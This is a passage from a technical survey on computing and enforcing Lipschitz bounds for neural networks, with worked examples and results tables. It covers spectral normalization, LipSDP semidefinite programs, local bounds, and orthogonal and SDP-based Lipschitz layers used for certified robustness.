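Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) limited the same norms for a different purpose in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns by following the discriminator's gradient. If the discriminator separates real and generated images perfectly, that gradient can become zero and the generator stops learning. Miyato's group therefore wanted to limit the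 discriminator's Lipschitz constant.

They divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm,

W̄ = W / σ(W),

so that every matrix has norm 1 and the product bound is 1. The norm has to be recomputed as the weights change, and a full singular value decomposition at every training step would be slow. They estimate it by power iteration:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute WᵀWv and rescale the result to length 1. This is the new v.
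3. Repeat step 2, then take ‖Wv‖ as the estimate of σ(W).

Each round multiplies the part of v along a singular direction by the square of its singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates. For the matrix diag(3, 0.5) and a starting v along (1, 1), the estimate is 2.15 at first and 2.999 after one round. One round per training step is enough because, as *Deep Generative Modelling* (2021) explains, the weights change so little between steps that the previous v is still nearly right. The estimate approaches σ(W) from below, which does little harm in training but matters in a certificate.

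For a convolution, Miyato's group rearrange the weights into a small matrix and normalize that. They note that its norm differs from the convolution's true norm by at most a fixed factor, but this factor can be large. A 3-by-3 grid whose nine weights are all 1/3 has length 1 as a list of nine numbers, so it already counts as normalized. Yet when applied to a uniformly grey picture, it triples every value away from the edges. For ten convolutions of this size, the product of the true norms can therefore be as large as 59,049, even though the bound computed from the small matrices is 1.

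Spectral normalization scales all singular values by the same factor, so diag(3, 0.5) becomes diag(1, 0.17). The Parseval correction would push both values towards 1. Miyato and colleagues consider it an advantage that the smaller values stay free, because training can then determine how many features a layer passes on. They also compare their method with weight normalization, which fixes the length of each row separately. This does not control the spectral norm, since two identical rows of length 1 form a matrix of norm √2.

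In experiments on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and ImageNet, GANs with spectral normalization produced images as good as or better than those from earlier methods of stabilizing training. The experiments did not test resistance to attack.

### Lipschitz-margin training

Both methods shrink the bound L, but the certified radius also depends on the lead. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained networks for both at once. Each training step goes as follows:

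1. Compute the class scores of the training images.
2. Compute L by power iteration on each linear layer, then combine the layers. Constants multiply along a chain and add where branches add.
3. Add √2 c L to every score except that of the correct class, where c is the radius the user wants.
4. Compute the usual loss from the altered scores and adjust the weights to reduce it.

In the earlier example, with scores of 5 and 2.2 and L = 4, choosing c = 0.5 means that step 3 raises the runner-up to 5.03. This is above the correct class, so the loss treats the picture as misclassified. Training can correct this by widening the lead or lowering L. If c is extremely large, the loss is lowest when the network gives every picture the same scores, which makes it perfectly robust but useless. The method adds about as much computation as one extra image in each training batch.

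They first tested the method on a small network for 28-by-28-pixel images. With ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012, enough to cover a change of one grey level in about nine pixels. The DeepFool attack needed a median distance of 0.97, about 80 times as far. Most of that gap came from the bound, which was 39.9 times the largest gradient they could find anywhere. With Lipschitz-margin training, the bound was only 1.42 times the largest gradient found, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02, slightly more than the median distance DeepFool had needed against the ordinarily trained network.

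They also trained a 16-layer residual network on SVHN with each of four methods and attacked the resulting networks with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimization to search for small disturbances. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network still classified correctly.

| Training method | No attack | Disturbance 0.2 | Disturbance 0.5 | Disturbance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
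| Weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) | 98.3 | 72.4 | 21.0 | 2.0 |
| Parseval network | 98.3 | 71.4 | 17.9 | 0.9 |
| Penalty on spectral norms | 98.3 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 1.4 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4 | 86.9 | 55.1 | 17.7 |

The Parseval network did no better than weight decay here. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute this to batch normalization, which rescales each channel by a learned factor and so can cancel a limit on the weights. Their own method includes these factors in L. The attack ran for only 100 iterations with no restarts, so a stronger one might lower all the figures.

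The guarantees for this deeper network were much weaker than its performance under attack. More than half of the test images had a certified radius above 0.029, while the attack failed on 55 per cent of all test images at a distance of 0.5. A variant with a changed architecture raised the median radius to 0.08, but its accuracy fell to 86 per cent.

### Why the product is loose

A network with two ReLUs can compute the absolute value exactly:

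|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x) with a matrix of spectral norm √2. The last layer adds the two ReLU outputs, and its matrix (1, 1) also has norm √2. Multiplying the norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, but |x| never changes faster than x, so the true constant is 1.

If x is positive and rises by 1, the output of the first layer changes by (1, −1), which has length √2. The ReLUs set the second entry to 0, and the last layer turns the remaining change of (1, 0) into 1. The last matrix would amplify the change by √2 only if both entries changed equally, which never happens. Taking the absolute value ten times in a row still gives |x|, but the product bound for that network is 1,024.

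*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) attributes the gap between calculated and measured sensitivity in trained image classifiers to two causes. The direction that a layer amplifies most may be one that the previous layer cannot produce, and ReLU and pooling tend to shrink distances.

Scaman and Virmaux estimated how much the product of layer norms can overstate a network's Lipschitz constant. If each matrix amplifies one direction far more than any other, and these directions are random and unrelated, then even the best pattern of active ReLUs at each layer passes on only about 1/π of the amplification that the product assumes. With five matrices and four ReLU layers between them, the product would be about 97 times too large. Their method, SeqLip, removes some of this excess by searching, between each pair of neighbouring matrices, for the pattern of active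 ReLUs with the largest amplification.

They tested it on networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, small enough to find the true Lipschitz constant almost exactly by checking a grid of input points.

| Matrices in the network | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

As the number of matrices rose from four to ten, the product bound grew almost 600-fold, while the sensitivity grew less than threefold. With ten matrices, the product bound was more than 1,100 times too large. For AlexNet, SeqLip lowered the estimate from 36.2 million to 5.45 million. The lower figure comes from an approximate search, so it is not strictly a proven bound, and nobody knew how far it was from the true value.

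### Why nobody computes the exact constant

Scaman and Virmaux also proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with a single layer of ReLUs. Exact robustness checks are NP-hard too.

A network with one output whose last layer adds up the ReLUs shows the difficulty. Wherever a set of ReLUs is active, the network's gradient is the sum of the corresponding rows of the first matrix. If every set can be active somewhere, the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest such sum. For |x| the rows are 1 and −1, the possible sums are 0, 1 and −1, and the constant is 1. The number of possible sets doubles with each added ReLU, from about a million for 20 ReLUs to about 10³⁰ for 100.

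The result applies only to the exact constant, so there may still be bounds tighter than the product that a computer can find quickly. For the |x| network, a semidefinite program built on the slope inequality for ReLU gives a bound of exactly 1.

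## LipSDP: a tighter bound by semidefinite programming

The product bound uses only the fact that ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs. The slope inequality is stronger because it also ensures that the output difference never has the opposite sign to the input difference. Control theorists had been using such inequalities in semidefinite programs since the 1990s, and *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey et al., 2019) applied this approach to neural networks with a method called LipSDP.

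### One hidden layer

Take the network

f(x) = W1 φ(W0 x + b0) + b1,

where φ applies ReLU, or any other function with slopes between 0 and 1, to each entry. Compare two inputs that differ by Δx. The inputs of the hidden neurons then differ by Δv = W0 Δx, their outputs by some vector Δu, and the network's outputs by W1 Δu. The network has the Lipschitz bound √ρ if

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖W1 Δu‖² ≥ 0

for every pair of inputs. No ρ can satisfy this if Δx and Δu are free to be anything, because a tiny Δx could then go with a huge Δu. The slope inequality links the two. For each neuron i,

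Δui (Δvi − Δui) ≥ 0.

Multiply each of these by 2ti, with ti ≥ 0, and add them up. If T is the diagonal matrix of the weights ti, the sum is

2 Δuᵀ T (W0 Δx − Δu) ≥ 0.

It is now enough to find weights for which ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖W1 Δu‖² is at least as large as this sum for all vectors Δx and Δu, whether or not the network can produce them. Moving everything to one side gives a matrix inequality:

[−ρI, W0ᵀT; TW0, −2T + W1ᵀW1] ≤ 0.

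The trained network's weights are known, and the unknowns ρ and ti appear only linearly, so finding the smallest feasible ρ is an SDP. The square root L = √ρ is then a proven Lipschitz bound. It holds for any biases b0 and b1 because they cancel.

### Two networks by hand

For the network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), W0 is the column (1, −1) and W1 is the row (1, 1). Give both neurons the same weight t. With s = Δu1 + Δu2 and d = Δu1 − Δu2, the quadratic form of the matrix is

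−ρΔx² + 2tΔx d − t d² + (1 − t)s².

It must never be positive. The term in s requires t ≥ 1, and the terms in Δx and d require ρ ≥ t. The smallest ρ is therefore 1, which gives L = 1. This is the true Lipschitz constant and half the product bound. The slope inequality prevents the two ReLU outputs from rising together, because the second neuron's input falls when x rises.

LipSDP does less well if one sign is changed. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. With W1 = (1, −1), the smallest feasible ρ is the minimum of t²/(t − 1) over t, which is 4 at t = 2. LipSDP therefore returns L = 2, no better than the product. The slope inequalities allow both neurons to have slope 1 at once, although ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are never active together. With biases, both neurons can be active at once, and ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x + 1) equals 2x between −1 and 1, so its Lipschitz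 constant is 2. This network has the same weight matrices, so a method that ignores biases must return at least 2 for both.

### Many layers

For a deeper network, each hidden layer k has its own difference vector Δxk, and every neuron in the network contributes a weighted slope inequality. The condition becomes

‖Wℓ Δxℓ‖² − ρ‖Δx0‖² + 2 Σ Δxk+1ᵀ Tk (Wk Δxk − Δxk+1) ≤ 0

for all difference vectors, where the sum runs over the ℓ hidden layers. This is again a single matrix inequality, with one row for each input and each hidden neuron. For one of the networks that Fazlyab's group trained on MNIST, the dataset of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 20 neurons, the matrix has 954 rows.

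Fazlyab and colleagues offered a version with one weight per neuron and a coarser one with one weight per layer. They timed both on a nine-core computer:

| Hidden layers | Hidden neurons in total | One weight per neuron | One weight per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5 s | 3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 28 s | 18 s |
| 1 | 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |
| 5 | 500 | 20 s | 3 s |
| 100 | 10,000 | 136 s | 40 s |
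| 500 | 50,000 | 708 s | 216 s |

In the single-layer rows, bounding a network with six times as many neurons takes about 140 times as long, which is not far from cubic growth. The deep networks seem to need less computation because the group split them into five-layer pieces, bounded each piece separately and multiplied the results. Multiplying brings back some of the looseness of the product bound. If the bound on each of 100 pieces is only 10 per cent too large, the final bound is about 13,800 times too large.

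On networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, the version of LipSDP with one weight per neuron gave smaller upper bounds than SeqLip and CPLip. CPLip is a method by Patrick Combettes and Jean-Christophe Pesquet whose computation time grows exponentially with the number of layers. Fazlyab's group concluded that the LipSDP bounds nearly equal the true Lipschitz constants, because they are close to the spectral norm of the plain matrix product Wℓ ... W1W0, which the paper presents as a lower bound on the true constant.

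The conclusion does not follow for every ReLU network. The matrix product describes the network with every ReLU replaced by the identity, which satisfies every slope inequality, so a method that uses only those inequalities cannot give a smaller bound. The true Lipschitz constant can be smaller if no input activates all the neurons at once. For example, the matrix product is 2 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), but the true constant is 1. Agreement with the matrix product therefore shows only that LipSDP gets nearly the best bound the slope inequalities allow.

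### The weights on pairs of neurons

The 2019 paper also proposed a third version, LipSDP-Network, and described it as the most accurate. This version had a weight for each pair of neurons as well as one for each neuron. The argument was that all neurons apply the same function φ, so a line between any two points on its graph has a slope between 0 and 1, even if the points belong to different neurons.

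That is true of the values of φ, but a Lipschitz bound concerns changes in those values, and the slope inequality can fail for the difference between two neurons' changes.

A small network makes the consequence plain:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

Here W0 = (1, 1) and W1 = (1, −1). If the single-neuron weights are zero and the pair has weight 1/2, then T = ½[1, −1; −1, 1]. This gives TW0 = 0 and −2T + W1ᵀW1 = 0, so the matrix inequality reduces to −ρ ≤ 0. It holds for ρ = 0, which would make f constant, but f(−1) = 0 and f(0) = 1. With weights only on single neurons, the SDP returns the correct value, L = 1.

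This also undermines a check in the 2019 paper, which presents the closeness of the LipSDP-Network bounds to the norm of the matrix product as a sign of accuracy. For f, the norm of W1W0 and the LipSDP-Network bound are both 0, even though the bound is invalid.

Patricia Pauli and others published the correction in 2021. ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, restrict T to diagonal matrices, citing the 2021 counterexamples. Losing the version that couples pairs of neurons matters little in practice, since it was already too slow for even modestly large networks. The times in the table come from the two valid versions. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, still list leaving out the coupling as a way to gain speed "at the expense of bound tightness", although their own theorem uses only diagonal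 weights. The coupled version never gave a tighter valid bound.

### Cutting the matrix into layers

Each layer of a network interacts directly only with its neighbours, so the large matrix has non-zero blocks only on its diagonal and next to it. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, exploit this by treating the layer number as time and the network as a system whose state passes through one layer per step. They look for a matrix Xk for each layer such that the quantity ΔxkᵀXkΔxk never increases from one layer to the next, much as a Lyapunov function never increases along a trajectory. The condition for one layer is

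[Xk, −WkᵀTk; −TkWk, 2Tk − Xk+1] ≥ 0.

At the input X0 = ρI, and at the last hidden layer Xℓ = WℓᵀWℓ. If the condition holds at every layer, the chain of inequalities gives ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖².

They also prove that if the single large inequality has a solution, so do the small ones, with the same ρ. The proof eliminates one layer at a time from the large matrix. For fully connected networks, the small inequalities are equivalent to those from chordal decomposition, an earlier approach by Newton and Papachristodoulou that uses a general theorem about matrices with such patterns of zeros.

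ul Abdeen and colleagues split the problem differently, into independent SDPs, one for each layer, and get back the product bound. They prove that the optimum of each SDP is the squared spectral norm of that layer's matrix, so the square root of the product of the optima is the product of the norms.

The matrices Xk passed between layers explain how the two results fit together. If every Xk must be a multiple of the identity, xk I, the best weights are Tk = xk+1 I and the condition becomes xk I ≥ xk+1 WkᵀWk. The smallest possible xk is then xk+1 times the squared norm of Wk, so ρ is the square of the product bound. Allowing Xk to be a full matrix lets the condition account for which directions of change matter to later layers, as well as the length of the change.

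In the |x| network, X1 = [1, 1; 1, 1], because the last layer only adds the two outputs, and a change of (1, −1) leaves their sum the same. With T = I and X0 = 1 the condition holds, which gives L = 1 again. If we replace X1 with a multiple of the identity, the smallest that works is 2I, which gives X0 = 4 and L = 2. No diagonal matrix gives a smaller bound here, so the improvement comes entirely from the off-diagonal entries.

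The small inequalities are quicker to solve, but each matrix Xk adds unknowns. On randomly generated fully connected networks, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer found that the single large inequality was faster up to a depth of about eight layers, and the split version was faster for deeper networks. Grouping a few layers together was faster still. For 32 layers of 32 neurons the fastest choice was eight groups of four layers, and for 32 layers of 64 neurons it was four groups of eight. All the groupings gave the same bound, as the theorem requires.

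ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani introduced in 2024, processes the network in a single pass from input to output. At each layer it solves a small SDP involving that layer's weights and passes a matrix to the next layer, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of layers. A faster variant replaces each SDP with a formula and needs no SDP solver, but its bounds are somewhat looser.

Another approach keeps the large matrix but does without a standard SDP solver. Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024 to drop the constraint and add a penalty for any positive eigenvalue of the matrix, which turns the problem into ordinary minimization with the gradient methods and software that machine-learning researchers already use. Such methods stop at approximate solutions, and an approximate solution is not yet a proof. But it can become one at a small price. If the largest remaining eigenvalue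 is ε, then

‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² + ε(‖Δx‖² + ‖Δx1‖² + ... + ‖Δxℓ‖²),

and product bounds for the earlier layers limit the hidden changes Δxk in terms of Δx. For a deep network those limits can be large, so ε has to be very small.

### Convolutions, pooling and shortcuts

LipSDP applies in principle to convolutional networks, as Fazlyab's group pointed out, but its matrices become very large. A layer with 16 channels on a 14-by-14 grid has 3,136 neurons, and a few such layers exhaust an ordinary computer's memory. When Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer tried the original LipSDP on stacks of convolutional layers for MNIST, only the smallest stack, with two layers of eight channels, fitted into 32 gigabytes of memory.

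Their own method, GLipSDP, describes a convolution as a system with memory that moves across the image in two directions, just as the leaky accumulator moves through time. The same small matrix applies to every pixel, so the problem size depends on the number of channels and the filter width rather than the image size. The bound is somewhat more conservative because the matrices Xk must be the same at every position, and because the method treats the image as a patch on an infinite grid, although a real layer cuts it off at the edges.

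A pooling layer with Lipschitz constant μ requires only that the matrix after it, multiplied by μ², not exceed the matrix before it. Average pooling over non-overlapping 2-by-2 windows has μ = 1/2. Max pooling over non-overlapping windows has μ = 1, but it also requires the matrices to be diagonal, which discards the directional information that made the SDP tighter than the product.

The improvement can be large for residual layers, where the simple bound adds the constants of the two branches. For example, y = u − ReLU(u) has slope 1 for negative u and 0 for positive u, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the simple bound is 2. Putting both branches in one matrix inequality gives the correct value of 1.

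These are the results for four of the image classifiers that Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer tested. The lower limit comes from an empirical search, so the true Lipschitz constant lies between it and the smallest upper bound. LipLT shifts the slope interval of the activations, as in loop shifting in control theory, and needs no optimization.

| Network | Lower limit | GLipSDP | Time | LipLT | Product bound |
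|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 18 layers, residual, fully connected | 13.3 | 13.6 | 229 s | 18.6 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, 18 layers, residual, convolutional | 15.3 | 101 | 89 s | 132 | 343 |
| MNIST, 4 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers | 5.1 | 22.2 | 4 hours | 26.0 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | 31.1 | 1,273 | 7.5 hours | 787 | 2,057 |

In the first row the bound exceeds the lower limit by less than 3 per cent, but in the second it is 6.6 times the lower limit. The last two networks were too large for the computer, so the group cut them into pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds. On the CIFAR-10 network, LipLT then gave a better bound than several hours of semidefinite programming. That network classifies only 64 per cent of test images correctly, far below what larger networks reach on the same dataset. So in 2024 the method gave nearly exact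 bounds for some small networks and poor ones for networks that were still modest by the standards of the field.

### Activations that sort

Many networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant use GroupSort instead of ReLU. GroupSort divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin. Sorting two lists never increases the distance between them, so GroupSort has Lipschitz constant 1. But it does not act on each neuron separately, so the slope inequality does not apply to it.

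One can write MaxMin with ReLUs, since max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) and min(x1, x2) = x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1). Pauli and colleagues show that LipSDP then gives ρ = 2, a bound of √2 ≈ 1.41 for a function whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound is loose for the same reason as for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Exactly one of the two ReLUs is active unless x1 = x2, but the slope inequalities allow both to be active. If both were, the output would be (x1, x1), and a change in x1 would grow by a factor of √2.

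Their remedy is a new constraint for each group. Sorting rearranges numbers, so the sum of a group is the same before and after. If Δv and Δu are the changes in a group's input and output, this means that

λ(‖Δv‖² − ‖Δu‖²) + γ((sum of Δv)² − (sum of Δu)²) ≥ 0

for every λ ≥ 0 and every γ, positive or negative, because the second bracket is always zero. Here a weight that ties neurons together is legitimate, because sorting really does link their outputs. The same approach covers Householder activations, which leave a group unchanged on one side of a plane and reflect it on the other.

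The group tested this on adversarially trained MaxMin networks that classify MNIST with more than 96 per cent accuracy. The sampled gradient in the table is the largest they found at 200,000 random inputs, so it is a lower bound on the true constant.

| Layers | Neurons per layer | Largest sampled gradient | SDP bound | Time | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 21.0 | 22.6 | 54 s | 23.5 |
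| 5 | 64 | 232 | 387 | 360 s | 521 |
| 8 | 256 | 207 | 642 | 612 s | 934 |
| 18 | 128 | 536 | 24,271 | 300 s | 74,167 |

For the smallest network, the group also checked every possible sorting pattern and got a bound of 22.0, which the SDP came within 3 per cent of. The SDP's advantage shrinks with depth, and with 18 layers its bound is a third of the product bound but 45 times the largest gradient anyone has found. Random sampling can miss the steepest points, so part of that gap may be real sensitivity. Rewriting MaxMin with ReLUs gave a looser bound than the plain product on every five-layer and eight-layer network it could handle.

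Attackers often work under a limit on the maximum norm instead. A Euclidean bound still applies if it is multiplied by the square root of the number of inputs, which is 28 for a picture of 784 pixels, but the result is usually looser than necessary. For the 16-neuron network, this conversion turns the bound of 22.6 on a single class score into 633. The group set up an SDP directly for the maximum norm, following the 2022 method of Wang and other researchers for ReLU networks. It gives a bound of 203, and the largest sampled value is 142.

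### Bounds for one region

All these bounds are global, so they hold between any two inputs, even ones that don't look like real images. A certificate for one image only needs a bound that holds near that image. Hashemi and colleagues adapted LipSDP to this case by computing which part of its activation function each neuron can reach for a given region of inputs.

The calculation starts from the limits on the network's inputs. Suppose a neuron receives 3x1 − 4x2 + 5, and both x1 and x2 lie within 0.1 of 1. The neuron's input is 4 at the centre and can move by at most 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so it stays between 3.3 and 4.7. A ReLU with this input is always active, so its slope is exactly 1 and Δu = Δv. A ReLU whose input is always negative has Δu = 0. Because both constraints are equations, their weights in the SDP may have either sign, which gives the solver more freedom. Only ReLUs whose input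 can cross zero keep the full slope interval from 0 to 1. For later layers, the group encloses each activation function between two straight lines over its input interval and carries the limits forward.

For the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x between 0.5 and 1.5, the first neuron is always active and the second is always inactive, so the local SDP returns the true Lipschitz constant, 1, while the global SDP returns 2. For x between −1 and 1, the inputs to both neurons can cross zero, and the local SDP also returns 2.

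Xu and Sivaranjani combine this idea with the layer-by-layer method of ECLipsE. For inputs within a distance δ of a centre point, a Lipschitz bound on the first layers limits how far any neuron's input can move. That narrows the neuron's slope interval, which tightens the bound for the next layer, and so on through the network. They report that as δ shrinks, the bound approaches the spectral norm of the matrix of derivatives at the centre, the lowest value any valid bound could take there. Unlike ECLipsE, their method does not require the lowest slope of each activation function to be 0.

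A local bound L holds only inside the region it was computed for, so the certified radius cannot extend beyond that region. If L was computed for a distance of 0.1 and the lead divided by √2 L is 0.4, the certified radius is only 0.1. A larger region allows a larger radius but raises L, so one has to search for the region size that gives the largest certified radius. A local bound must also be recomputed for every picture, whereas one global bound works for all pictures, including new ones.

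## Layers that cannot exceed a chosen bound

LipSDP gives a tight bound for a trained network but is awkward to use during training. The set of weights that satisfy a given bound is not convex, so training needs a projection or a penalty to keep the weights in that set. Wang and Manchester report in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) that these extra steps become a major bottleneck at about 1,000 neurons.

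The alternative is to build the constraint into the formula for the weights. For example, a single weight stays between −1 and 1 if it is written as w = tanh θ and θ is trained instead. Every θ gives a weight in this range, so ordinary gradient descent works without corrections. A whole layer needs a formula that turns any values of the free parameters into a weight matrix that satisfies the bound. Brau and colleagues point out that the weights of ordinary matrix layers can be computed once after training and stored, so the finished network runs as fast as an unconstrained one. Control theorists had earlier found formulas that generate all suitable controllers from a free parameter, and *Synthesis of Data-Driven Nonlinear State Observers using Lipschitz-Bounded Neural Networks* (2023) suggests that this work motivated Wang and Manchester's method.

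Most of these layers have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so a chain of them does too. Multiplying the input or output by γ gives a network with bound γ.

### Orthogonal layers

Spectral normalization is a map of this kind, but it limits only the largest singular value and lets the others shrink. For example, it turns diag(3, 0.5) into diag(1, 1/6), and ten of these matrices in a row shrink changes along the second axis by a factor of about 60 million. Gradients shrink in the same way during training because they pass back through the same matrices.

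Shrinking also weakens certificates. If a two-class classifier assigns classes by the sign of a score F with Lipschitz constant 1, then |F(x)| is at most the distance from x to the decision boundary. The two are equal only if F changes at the full rate of 1 all the way from x to the boundary.

An orthogonal matrix Q, for which QᵀQ = I, preserves every length. The Parseval correction only pulls weights towards such matrices, but two formulas produce them exactly. Both start from a skew-symmetric matrix A = θ − θᵀ, for which Aᵀ = −A. Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter used the Cayley transform in 2021:

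Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists because the eigenvalues of A are imaginary, so none equals −1. Transposing swaps I + A and I − A, and these two matrices commute, so QQᵀ = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹(I − A)⁻¹(I + A) = I.

For θ = [0, 0.5; 0, 0], A = [0, 0.5; −0.5, 0] and

Q = [1, −0.5; 0.5, 1] · [1, −0.5; 0.5, 1] / 1.25 = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6].

Both columns have length 1 and their product is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Q rotates the plane by 53 degrees.

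In the same year Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi used the matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + ..., which is orthogonal because exp(A)ᵀ exp(A) = exp(−A) exp(A) = I. For the same A it gives [0.878, 0.479; −0.479, 0.878], a rotation by 29 degrees in the other direction. A computer has to cut the series off, so the result is only nearly orthogonal. The first three terms give columns of length 1.008, and a hundred such layers could amplify a change by a factor of 2.2.

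Both formulas add computation to every training step. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the weights within the set of orthogonal matrices instead of using a map.

### Convolutions, one frequency at a time

A convolution with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 image is a matrix with 65,536 rows, too large to invert at every training step. If the filter wraps around at the edges, so that the left edge of the image borders the right edge, the discrete Fourier transform splits this matrix into small blocks. The transform writes each channel as a sum of waves, and the convolution acts on each frequency separately, mixing the 64 channels by a 64-by-64 matrix of complex numbers.

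Because the transform preserves lengths, apart from a fixed factor that cancels, the gain of the convolution is the largest spectral norm among these small matrices, just as the H-infinity norm is the largest gain over all frequencies. With one channel, each matrix is a single number. For the 3-by-3 grid whose weights are all 1/3, this number has size 3 for a uniformly grey picture and 1 for stripes one pixel wide.

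An orthogonal convolution applies the Cayley transform to the small matrix at each frequency, with conjugate transposes in place of transposes. Nearly half of the frequencies are redundant because pixel values are real, so 32 × 17 = 544 inversions of 64-by-64 matrices are enough. The layer takes the Fourier transform of the image, multiplies by the resulting matrix at each frequency and transforms back.

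Brau and colleagues note that the resulting filter is as large as the image, so in practice the layer has to work in the frequency domain even after training. It also needs two Fourier transforms for every image. The exponential formula uses ordinary small filters, but it replaces one convolution with 6 to 12.

### Residual layers from a matrix inequality

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, found a single condition behind several kinds of bounded layer. Let W be any matrix with one column per neuron, and let T be a diagonal matrix with positive entries such that T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues. Then the layer

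h(x) = x − 2W T⁻¹ ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

The proof needs only the slope inequality. Take two inputs that differ by Δx. The inputs of the neurons differ by Δv = WᵀΔx and their outputs by Δu. Expanding the square gives

‖Δh‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 4 Δvᵀ T⁻¹ Δu + 4 Δuᵀ T⁻¹ WᵀW T⁻¹ Δu.

Because T dominates WᵀW, the last term is at most 4 Δuᵀ T⁻¹ Δu. Therefore

‖Δh‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² − 4 Σ Δui (Δvi − Δui) / Ti ≤ ‖Δx‖²,

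since every term of the sum is nonnegative.

With one neuron, W = T = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|. Adding the Lipschitz constants of the two branches would give a bound of 3, but the true constant is 1. Replacing the 2 with a larger factor c would push the constant above 1, because x − c ReLU(x) has slope 1 − c for positive x.

Any rule for choosing T gives a new layer, and several earlier designs correspond to particular rules. For W = [1, 1; 0, 1], WᵀW = [1, 1; 1, 2], and the rules give:

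| Rule | Choice of Ti | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex potential layer (CPL, 2022) | The squared spectral norm of W, for every neuron | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Almost-orthogonal layer (AOL, 2022) | The sum of the absolute values in row i of WᵀW | 2 | 3 |
| SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL, 2023), with q1 = 2 and q2 = 1 | The same sum, with the entry in column j multiplied by qj/qi | 1.5 | 4 |

A smaller Ti lets neuron i act more strongly. The SLL rule has a positive number qi for each neuron, so training can adjust how the available strength is divided among the neurons. The row sums are valid by a theorem of Semyon Gershgorin, which implies that a symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

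The original AOL layer is linear and multiplies the input by W T^(−1/2), which has spectral norm at most 1 under the same condition on T. For W = diag(3, 0.5), this matrix is the identity, whereas spectral normalization gives about diag(1, 0.17). Araujo and colleagues prove that, among the choices of T that pass Gershgorin's test, the AOL rule brings W T^(−1/2) closest to having orthonormal columns.

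The AOL and SLL rules need only the entries of WᵀW. The CPL rule needs the spectral norm. A power iteration that stops early underestimates this norm, which makes T too small.

SLL's first implementation had a similar fault. It divided by qi + 0.000001 instead of qi to avoid division by zero. For a single neuron with W = 1 and q = 0.000001, T is then 0.5 instead of 1, and the layer becomes x − 4 ReLU(x), whose Lipschitz constant is 3. Kai Hu and others noticed the error, and Araujo and colleagues published a correction that uses exponentials of the parameters, which are never zero. The corrected networks certify fewer images at larger radii, where AOL certifies more than they do on CIFAR-10.

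A residual layer adds its result to its input, so the two must have the same width. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) builds networks from SLL layers. It pads the input with zeros to the width of the layers and ends with a weighted sum whose weight vector has length 1.

### Sandwich layers

A chain of layers that each respect the bound can still be far below it as a whole, for the same reason that the product bound is loose. Wang and Manchester's sandwich layer places the activation between two matrices:

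h' = √2 Aᵀ Ψ φ(√2 Ψ⁻¹ B h + b), where AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

Here Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and φ is ReLU or any other function with slopes between 0 and 1. A rectangular version of the Cayley transform produces A and B from free parameters.

To see that the Lipschitz constant is at most 1, let Δu be the change in the output of φ and put p = ΨΔu. Weighting each neuron's slope inequality by the square of its entry in Ψ gives ‖p‖² ≤ √2 pᵀBΔh. Since AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ,

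‖Δh'‖² = 2‖Aᵀp‖² = 2‖p‖² − 2‖Bᵀp‖² ≤ 2√2 pᵀBΔh − 2‖Bᵀp‖² = ‖Δh‖² − ‖Δh − √2 Bᵀp‖².

The right-hand side is at most ‖Δh‖².

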